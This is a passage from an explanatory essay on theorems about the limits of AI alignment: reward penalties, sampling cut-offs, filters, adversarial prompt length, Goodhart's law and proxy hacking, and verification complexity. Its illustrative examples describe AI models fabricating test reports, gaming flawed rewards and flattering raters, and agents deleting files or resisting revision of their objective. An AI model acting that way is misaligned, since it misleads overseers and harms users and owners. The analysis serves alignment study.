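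With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum scores only about 0.0000002 points higher than a model that never fabricates and otherwise keeps the starting model's proportions, so the remaining probability doesn't reflect any great resistance in the model. The penalty keeps that probability above zero because each further cut saves less expected reward as the probability shrinks, while the logarithm in the penalty keeps growing.

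Korbak and colleagues also describe a training target that rules out forbidden replies entirely. For a chatbot that must never curse, the target sets the probability of every reply with a curse to zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other replies the same. A network may be unable to represent this target exactly, but a program outside it can produce the same result by discarding each reply that contains a curse and drawing another. The program must recognise every forbidden reply, which is easier for curses than for fabricated test results.

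The formula also depends on conditions that real training may not meet. There must be a reward gap, because if a fabrication scores as well as an honest reply, the relative odds of the two stay the same at any $\beta$. And the optimum applies to each prompt separately, whereas developers train on a sample of prompts and rely on generalisation for the rest.

### How close training comes to the optimum

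The title of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* may suggest a floor under misbehaviour, but the paper concerns a limit on reward. In it, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the largest average reward that any method can reach with a fixed reward function, a fixed starting model and a fixed allowance for departing from it. The greatest possible gain is

$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)\big].$$

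In the fabrication example with $\beta=0.5$, the two divergences are about 0.09 and 0.01, so the gain is $0.5\times0.10=0.05$ points. That equals the 5-point loss per fabrication times the 1% of replies that were fabricated. The gain reaches the limit here because almost no fabrications remain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues can estimate the limit before any training by sampling the starting model's replies. They compared it with the results of three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, on summarising posts and on giving safe replies to prompts that invite harmful ones. All three fell well short of the possible reward at every level of departure tested. Best-of-$N$, a simpler method that draws $N$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score, came close. If 1% of replies are fabricated and the scores are accurate, this method returns a fabrication only when all $N$ independent draws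 are fabricated, which has probability $0.01^N$, or one in ten billion for $N=5$. Reaching the highest rewards in the experiments took almost 10,000 draws per query, which is too many for practical use.

However, average reward is a poor measure of rare failures. In the fabrication example, a method that achieved 99% of the possible gain would still leave one fabrication in 10,000 replies. That is 100,000 in a billion, compared with 460 at the optimum, and an ordinary comparison of average rewards could easily miss the difference.

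Real training can also suppress outputs that nobody meant to suppress. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), both rewards and penalties tend to move probability towards the token that already ranks first. Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in models trained on mathematics, logic and programming problems. They let each model try every problem many times, often thousands, both before and after training, and compared which problems it solved at least once. After training, one model solved 48 problems it had not solved before, but no longer solved 175 that it had. On puzzles about counting legs, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 4% to 28%, but lowered the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

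The lost outputs were correct answers, so these experiments don't measure how well training removes a tendency to misbehave. Moving probability towards the top-ranked token would make a low-ranked bad reply less likely, but it could make a bad reply that ranks first more likely.

### Samplers that cut off unlikely words

Deployed systems often don't draw from the full set of tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system chooses only between A and B. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an early language model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald". A threshold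 of 0.95 rules out every other continuation.

A cut-off can therefore make the rate of some misbehaviour exactly zero. Suppose a fabricated test report has to begin with the word "Passed", and after some prompt the model gives 97% probability to a different first word. A 95% cut-off leaves only that other word, so the fabrication can't occur after that prompt, and the claim that the rate is always positive is false there.

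But the sampler applies the cut-off to each token separately, so it can still produce an unlikely combination of fairly likely tokens. Suppose a misleading report results only if the system picks the second most likely token at ten separate points, where the first has a probability of 85% and the second 10%. Together they reach 95%, so the sampler keeps both and rescales the 10% to about 10.5%. The cut-off therefore raises the probability of the misleading report from $10^{-10}$ to about $1.7\times10^{-10}$.

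The cut-off also gives less protection when the model's probabilities are spread over many tokens, as they may well be in an unfamiliar situation. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes how top-p keeps more tokens in that case.

Finlayson et al. (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping tokens whose probability is below a threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could occur in real text, though it also drops some tokens that could. The guarantee doesn't rule out lies or threats, since these can also occur in real text.

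At the extreme, a system always picks the most likely token. Google Cloud describes responses at this setting as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible. Apart from that variation, the system either always misbehaves on a given prompt or never does. Its rate of misbehavior in use is then the share of prompts for which picking the most likely token each time produces a bad reply.

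### Filters around a trained model

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training *support-preserving* if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards. Penalised reward training has this property for any positive $\beta$ and finite rewards. Their first theorem states that harmful outputs with nonzero probability before training still have nonzero probability afterwards if training multiplies each one's probability by a positive factor. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't limit how small the factor can be.

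Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that may query the model at most $q$ times per prompt, for example to draw $q$ candidate replies. They state that every such filter leaves a harm rate of at least some positive constant. This is too broad as worded, because a filter that answers every prompt with the same refusal needs no queries and lets nothing harmful through. The statement is more plausible for filters that must choose among the model's own replies, since all the candidates could be harmful, but the constant may shrink as $q$ grows. The supporting theorems show only that some hard cases exist, such as harm that depends on a cryptographically hidden feature, not that ordinary misbehaviour is that hard to recognise.

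The measurements bear more directly on the floor claim. Dutt and colleagues gave models prompts chosen to elicit harmful replies, and had filters select the least risky-looking candidate. With the filter that usually did best, they report these harm rates:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
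| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

They conclude that the rates level off above zero, but the data are also consistent with a continuing slow decline. The decline slows markedly for the smallest model but hardly at all for the largest, whose rate fell by an average of 29% for each fourfold increase in queries up to 16, and by another 25% from 16 to 64. All nine combinations of these three models with three filters were still improving at the largest budget.

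The method of judging replies is a more serious weakness. A program labelled replies as harmful by looking for signs such as step-by-step instructions and technical terms for security exploits, and it counted refusal phrases as evidence against harm. This method can flag a useful explanation of how to fix a security flaw and may miss a harmful reply written in plain words. If the program flagged every possible reply to 9% of the prompts, the measured rate could never fall below 9%, even for a harmless model. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges, and don't present the results as definitive lower bounds or as proof that alignment is impossible.

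If each of the largest model's replies had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, an accurate filter choosing among 16 candidates would return a harmful reply about once in eight billion prompts. The measured rate was 12%, so either the filter often picked harmful replies when harmless ones were available, or the failures were concentrated on certain prompts where nearly every candidate counted as harmful. Generating more candidates would help little with such prompts, though further training on them might.

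### Prompts as evidence

The fabrication rate of 460 in a billion applied to one kind of request. A different prompt can change the odds, which is the point Sornette and colleagues emphasize most. They think inhibition is possible but depends on circumstances, and they expect it to weaken under pressure or when one side has great leverage. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about how far a prompt can shift the odds.

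They describe the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. A prompt $s$ then works as evidence about which part is producing the text, much as each further sentence helps a reader to tell which of two authors wrote a page. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved part become

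$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Wolf and colleagues assume that text typical of the ill-behaved part keeps adding evidence for that part, averaging at least $k$ *nats* per sentence. One nat multiplies the odds by $e$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence adds one nat, the odds are even after about 14 sentences, because $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million. After 19 sentences, the ill-behaved part has more than 99% of the weight.

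The theorem scores behaviour from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good). It assumes that the ill-behaved part's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length of about

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

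sentences. Making the ill-behaved part rarer helps only slowly. If $\alpha$ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the length needed for even odds rises from 14 sentences to 28. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds about seven sentences at one nat each. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, adds a number roughly proportional to its own length.

This is a strong existence claim, because the model would behave on such an input almost as badly as its ill-behaved part. It implies nothing about how often ordinary users would send one. It also requires that prompts can be long enough, and Wolf and colleagues accept that a limit on length could in theory protect a model. If users could enter at most 50 sentences, and each sentence could supply at most one nat of evidence for the ill-behaved part, then a part with an initial weight of $e^{-60}$ would have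 odds of about one in 22,000 after even the worst prompt.

Training might make the evidence stronger while making the ill-behaved part rarer. Wolf and colleagues tested versions of the language model Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract the ill-behaved part from a real model, so they used a separately trained model in its place. Their estimate of $k$ was about five times as high after alignment training as before. If training cut $\alpha$ from 1% to one in a million but raised $k$ from 1 to 5, the odds would be even after three sentences instead of five. Wolf and colleagues treat this effect of training as a conjecture.

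### The mixture assumption

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, at first thought he had a counterexample to the theorem. His imaginary model answers A with a probability of 80%. Otherwise, it answers C if the prompt is empty and B after any other prompt. Only C counts as bad, so no prompt can make bad behaviour more likely than 20%. But the theorem requires an ill-behaved part that misbehaves after *every* prompt, and the part that answers B or C misbehaves only after the empty one. Shah had thought it was enough for that part to misbehave after *some* prompt. He withdrew the counterexample but still wasn't convinced that he had learned much from the theorem, because it assumes that bad behaviour is always available and that a prompt can always supply more evidence for it.

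Another reader traced the difficulty to the theorem's treatment of the model as a mixture. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a million, independently each time. It can always misbehave, and its good and bad sentences are easy to tell apart. Yet after 14 sentences of evidence, or 14,000, the chance of a bad sentence is still one in a million. The theorem doesn't apply, because this model has no part that always behaves badly and whose weight the prompt could increase. The same holds for a model that can disregard some sentences in its prompt or switch characters partway through a text. On this reading, the theorem is a sound formal version of a common picture of language models, in which the model infers from the text so far what kind of character is speaking and continues in that character.

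Whether real models fit this picture is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models' internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters. When they tested one trait, the model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the formula. Both results are consistent with a mixture, but the second depends on the stand-in, and neither shows that the ill-behaved part would stay bad after every prompt. Training a model to give less weight to such evidence in its prompts would directly undermine the assumption, even if every bad output kept a positive probability.

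## Proofs about specifying the objective

Stronger reward training can make fabricated test reports as rare as developers like, but only if honest reports score higher. Suppose human raters find fabrications slightly more convincing, so the reward model scores them 0.1 points higher. If 1% of the starting model's replies are fabrications, penalised training multiplies their odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ their share rises to 1.2%, and with stronger training at $\beta=0.01$ it reaches 99.6%.

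*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a mixture,

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is how acceptable a reply really is and $s$ is a spurious component, such as how thorough the reply looks. Training favours replies that are high in either. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable replies even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability well. Developers can correct an error like this once they notice it. Several researchers have tried to prove that some error must always remain, or that even a small one is dangerous.

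### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Marilyn Strathern gave the usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective. Another of its examples is a program in a boat-racing game that went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course.

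A low admission rate may be a fair sign of a good university as long as nobody is trying to lower it. Once somebody is, any step that lowers the rate will work, including steps that make the university worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which is an observation about what tends to happen, so it doesn't show that every proxy must fail or how badly.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and the true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

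The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, it has eight policies, and one with a higher proxy score is never worse for the owner, because gaining a counted room always makes up for losing the kitchen. This fails for a proxy that counts only the attic, because cleaning just the attic would score higher than cleaning both other rooms, which the owner values more.

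The proxy that counted two rooms becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, on half of all days, it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it averages 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy score while lowering the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. A constant reward gives every policy the same score, so it cannot guide learning.

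The proof is short for policies that can make one random choice at the start and stick to it. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. Mixing these two in different proportions produces every value in between on each reward. Suppose another policy has the same true value as a mixture with 60% of the best policy, but the same proxy score as a mixture with 70%. A mixture with 65% then has a higher true value and a lower proxy score than this policy, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank policies identically. A longer proof covers policies that choose at random afresh at each step. The result still holds within the smaller set of policies that are close to optimal on the proxy.

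For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. One can find it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently tie, with no other pair having changed order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition, that the policies must differ in more than one way. If they differ only in how often the robot cleans the attic, any reward must increase with cleaning, decrease with it, or be constant.

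Computers store weights with limited precision, so a real network can represent only finitely many policies, and the positive result technically applies to it. But the result guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which may differ from the true reward by a single tie in how policies are ranked, and it doesn't help developers find that proxy.

The definition is also very strict, because it counts a reversal even if the loss is tiny or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. The theorem therefore supports none of the four claims about a particular trained system, but it does support the narrower claim that a rising proxy score alone can't certify that behaviour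 is improving.

Other researchers use a looser definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) accepts that a perfectly aligned reward is impossible in many domains, such as driving. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that does best on it has a lower true value than some reference policy, such as the one developers started with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a reward using feedback and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward isn't hackable in this sense. The corrected reward may still contain some error, but optimising it won't produce a policy that is worse than the reference policy.

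An agent with a correct reward can still choose badly if it plans with an imperfect model of its surroundings. For example, a delivery robot whose map lacks a staircase may choose the worse of two routes while pursuing the right goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if policies may change over time, any two world models that each rank some policy above another will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless the models rank all policies identically. Restricting the agent to finitely many policies does not guarantee that it avoids these reversals, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which every reversal stays below a chosen size. This failure is closer to an honest mistake than to misbehavior, but it limits what a perfect specification of the objective could achieve.

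### Leaving out something that matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how much harm an incomplete objective can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

Suppose an agent divides 30 hours of computing time a week between a website's features ($x$ hours), its appearance ($y$) and its security ($z$). The owner's true value is

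$$V=\log_2 x+\log_2 y+\log_2 z,$$

so each doubling of the time spent on an attribute adds one point and each halving costs one. The proxy counts only features and appearance. The agent starts with 20 hours on security and gradually moves them to the other two:

| Hours on security | Hours on each of the others | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
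| 5 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 14.9995 | 7.8 | −2.2 |

The proxy and the true value rise together at first. After the second row, each further gain on the proxy lowers the true value, which falls without limit. The proxy keeps rising toward 7.82 without reaching it, so an owner who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

The theorem needs two conditions for unlimited loss. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If losing all security lowered the owner's result by only three points, the total loss would have a limit too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed a system that recommends content, with four valued attributes: advertising revenue,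 quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two attributes the proxy counted, optimisation eventually made the overall result worse than at the start.

This result comes closest, among those on proxies, to a claim that some tendency to misbehave must remain, since neither more training nor a better optimiser helps. It applies when the objective stays fixed and incomplete and an agent pursues it as far as possible. An agent that stopped at ten hours of security would have found the best division.

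Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can prevent the loss. One is to let the agent alter only the attributes that its objective mentions. An agent that began with 2 hours on features, 8 on appearance and 20 on security could then move to 5 on features and 5 on appearance, with security still at 20, and its gain on the proxy would be a real gain. However, it is difficult to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

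The other change is to revise the proxy as conditions change. At the start of the table, an extra hour on features or appearance is worth about four times as much as an hour on security, so the proxy should count those two. Once all three have ten hours, the owner should stop the agent. Revising the proxy works if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't obstruct the revision. If the agent may waste resources arbitrarily, the owner's only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

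### Extreme errors in the reward

Developers hope that the penalty for moving away from the starting model will limit the damage from a flawed reward, because reward models tend to be most accurate on ordinary replies. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can't guarantee this if the errors are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. They define $X$ as heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$.

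Suppose the chance that a reply's error exceeds $x$ is $x^{-3}$ in one case (a heavy tail) and $e^{-x}$ in another (a light tail). A model can raise its average reward by 10 points or more if it gives a reply with an error above 1,000 once in every 100 answers. It can do the same with an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers. The KL divergence from the starting model is then:

| Error in the rare replies | How often they occur | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
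|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the errors grow, so the penalty becomes negligible while the reward stays high. The model otherwise behaves like the starting model and is no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

"Catastrophic" here means that the true value fails to rise, not that it collapses. The replies that exploit the error can be arbitrarily rare, so the theorem sets no minimum rate for them. It shows that a high reward and a small divergence together are no evidence that training has reduced the starting model's tendency to misbehave. But it proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training would more likely end with a high reward and a large divergence, in which case the true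 value might still rise.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

It matters a great deal that the errors are independent of quality. Suppose the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores replies exactly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, and otherwise makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is more than 300,000 times as likely to come from a near-average reply with a large error as from a reply whose quality is 6. Selecting for ever higher scores would therefore return near-average replies, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why strong optimisation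 against small reward models made replies worse in earlier experiments.

They also measured two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 replies from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, but using the best they found in 1% of replies would have added less than 0.03 points of reward and about 13 nats of divergence. They could measure only total scores, from which they inferred that the errors were probably light-tailed too.

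Later work mostly agrees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. To study heavier tails, the researchers raised the scores to powers of up to 10, trained a small language model on the altered scores, and judged its replies with a stronger reward model. Under the usual penalty, the scores from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed.

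The collapse largely disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence*, which reacts more strongly when a few replies become much more likely than before. In the example with the $x^{-3}$ tail, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for errors above 1,000 and 18.4 for errors above a million, so the penalty grows as the exploitation becomes more extreme. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a limit on this divergence limits how far the reward can rise. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore partly a weakness of the KL penalty. But extreme scores can also occur without anyone altering the reward. The same paper describes attacks that search for meaningless token strings and find some with abnormally high rewards.

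Estimates of tail heaviness can be unstable when samples are small. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied programs that score the toxicity of text, and compared one language model with and without noise in its inputs. The estimated index of tail heaviness differed between the two versions by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Scores that can't exceed 1 also falsely suggested heavy tails, an effect that disappeared after a change of scale. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates were stable in this way. Kwa and colleagues' finding is reasonable evidence about ordinary text, but a sample of 30,000 is weak evidence about an error that occurs once in a billion replies.

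### What feedback can convey

Even a perfect optimiser can't act on wishes that never reach it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a channel with a limited capacity. A person first forms a judgement about what they want and then expresses it, and the narrower of these two stages limits how much information gets through. If $M$ different wishes are equally likely and the feedback carries at most $C$ units of information, the average loss is at least

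$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest loss from giving someone the response meant for their wish, and $\varepsilon+\Delta$ is the smallest loss from giving them a response meant for a different wish. When a response is either right or wrong, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\Delta$ is 1.

For example, a client wants one of 1,024 designs and can respond only by pressing one of eight buttons. Singling out a design takes 10 bits and a button carries at most 3. Since $\log 2$ is one bit, the error rate is at least

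$$1-\frac{3+1}{10}=60\%.$$

The real minimum is over 99%, because the system can tell apart only eight of the designs. The bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples. A million earlier clients could teach the system what each button usually means, but they couldn't add information to the next client's choice.

This floor applies to feedback of fixed capacity and assumes one message for each wish. A client who answers four such questions can supply up to 12 bits, more than the 10 required, and the floor disappears. The limit is more serious when the missing information never enters the feedback, as with fabricated answers that raters can't spot. Cao adds that once a system has extracted the useful information, further optimisation tends to fit the quirks of the feedback, which may help explain why models learn to flatter.

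### When people want different things

A system could in principle learn what one client wants by asking enough questions, but it can't learn what a group wants if the members disagree and nobody has decided how to resolve the disagreement. Großmann separates these two problems and adds that people's wishes change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems.

Suppose three partners in a shop must agree on how its chatbot should handle complaints:

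| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refund | Replace | Repair |
| Ben | Replace | Repair | Refund |
| Carla | Repair | Refund | Replace |

Two of the three prefer a refund to a replacement, two prefer a replacement to a repair, and two prefer a repair to a refund. Whatever the chatbot does, a majority would rather it did something else. No reward function can match all three majority preferences, because it would have to score refunds above replacements, replacements above repairs, and repairs above refunds. More data would not help, because the preferences are already fully known.

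The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can always meet three modest conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and not simply follow one person. Großmann cites Eckersley (2018), who used impossibility results from this field to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. He also cites Ge and colleagues (2024), who showed that standard ways of turning human preferences into a reward function can violate basic rules of consistency.

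These theorems show that no system can please everyone, but a system that displeases some people isn't necessarily misbehaving. If the partners agree that Ana decides about complaints, the chatbot does nothing wrong by following her choice, even though Ben and Carla would have chosen otherwise. Problems arise when developers leave the choice to the training method. Suppose 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones. A reward model trained on all their ratings together may score blunt answers higher, and a model trained using that reward model may then be blunt with everyone. Any model that treats everyone alike will give at least 40% of users a style they don't want. A model can avoid this by first asking each user which style they prefer.

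One reply is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, rather than values everyone already agrees on, as Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but objects that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. That is true, but courts and elections work despite disagreement about their design. A procedure also fixes the target in advance, which Großmann says is necessary because people can otherwise call almost any bad outcome "unintended" after the fact.

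### Objectives that stay open to revision

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions with contracts, which are almost always incomplete because nobody can foresee every case or afford to draft terms for it. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or let a third party such as a judge fill the gaps. The paper accepts that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible, and concludes that researchers should design systems on the assumption that the reward will differ from what people want.

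One such design makes the system uncertain about its own goal. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share the same objective, but the machine doesn't know what it is and has to infer it from the person's behaviour. Suppose an agent considers deleting some old files, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this would be worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance that it would cost 20. Deleting them is worth $-2$ points on average, and leaving them alone is worth 0. If asking costs 1 point and the owner approves only when deletion is a good idea, asking is worth

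$$0.6\times10-1=5.$$

The agent therefore asks, and it does so because that serves its goal. No separate rule has to force it.

The agent has an incentive to ask only while it is unsure enough about what the owner wants. If it is 99% sure that the owner wants the files gone, deleting them at once is worth 9.7 points and asking is worth 8.9, so it deletes them without asking. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Großmann cites work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) on learning an uncertain target from behaviour, but objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people intend. An agent that draws the wrong conclusion from it may become confident and stop asking. Assistance games remove the fixed, incomplete objective on which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends, but they need a sound way of learning from people. A rule outside the agent could still require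 it to ask before any irreversible action, however sure it is.

### Limiting the optimisation or the task

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict the policies a system can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't optimise a reward. They list *quantilisers* among the alternatives. A quantiliser ranks the starting model's possible replies by score and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth, so no reply can become more than ten times as likely as before. A meaningless string with an enormous score and a starting probability of one in a billion would rise to at most one in 100 million, whereas a full optimiser would choose it every time. The method gives less protection against common faults, since fabricated reports that start at 1% of replies and score highest could still rise to 10%.

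*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of optimisation to each prompt. The method draws several replies and estimates how their scores are spread near the top. If high scores are rare, it favours the highest-scoring reply. If many replies score near the maximum (a heavy tail, in the paper's terms), it chooses more cautiously. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, this worked better than using either approach for every prompt.

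Developers could also limit the reward itself. Kwa and colleagues note that this would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new specification error. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a fixed gain or loss, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at that limit to one ten times as large.

Some narrow tasks can be specified completely. A program that sorts a list of names has to return the same names in alphabetical order, and nothing else matters if returning a list is all it can do. Even Großmann accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. But a narrow reward can still be unsafe. Skalse and colleagues point out that if a reward for one task stands in for everything people care about, that pair of objectives will be hackable. An agent that sorts the same list with full access to a company's server might delete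 other files to free up memory. The original specification was complete only because the program could do so little, and confining the agent to a single working folder would restore most of the protection that limit provided.

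## Proofs about certifying safe behaviour

A programmer can specify exactly what a name-sorting program should do and prove that it does so for lists of every length. Even if developers could specify a language model's behaviour that exactly, someone would still have to show that the model meets the specification. Several theorems from logic and computer science limit what any method of checking can achieve, and some researchers conclude from them that nobody can ever certify an advanced AI system as safe.

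### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

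Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length. To see how the proof works for safety, suppose a checker could tell for every program whether it is safe, and that a program which never does anything counts as safe. To find out whether some program $M$ stops on an input $w$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ and then wipes a database. The new program is safe if $M$ runs for ever, because it never reaches the second step, and unsafe if $M$ stops. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a safe action in place of the wiping.)

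Computer scientists call such a question *undecidable*, which means that no single method gives the right answer for every program. Many programs are still easy to verify. For example, anyone can see from the code of a program that only prints "no" and stops that it will never wipe a database. The theorem implies only that a checker which is never wrong must leave some programs without an answer.

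The proof applies to ordinary software as well as AI. No method can determine for every payroll program whether it will ever pay a negative wage, yet companies rely on payroll software. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the same theorem to show that no algorithm can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it counts as an artificial general intelligence.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so an observer can in principle find out which. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because their context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once) and numerical precision are limited. But even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, so for real systems the problem is how long checking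 takes.

### How much work checking can take

The best-known result about the difficulty of verification dates from 2017, when Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, as Großmann recounts. Each unit in such a network passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once a checker fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern violates the property. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Running the network once is enough to confirm a proposed violation. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can quickly find a violation, or rule one out, in every network.

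Yao proves a similar result by building a policy from a logical formula whose variables are each true or false. The policy acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the others, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. A single counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly rules out counterexamples for every formula. Yao extends the result to small error tolerances, and argues that certifying any sufficiently complex system to a tolerance of one in a billion, as in aviation or medicine, is intractable.

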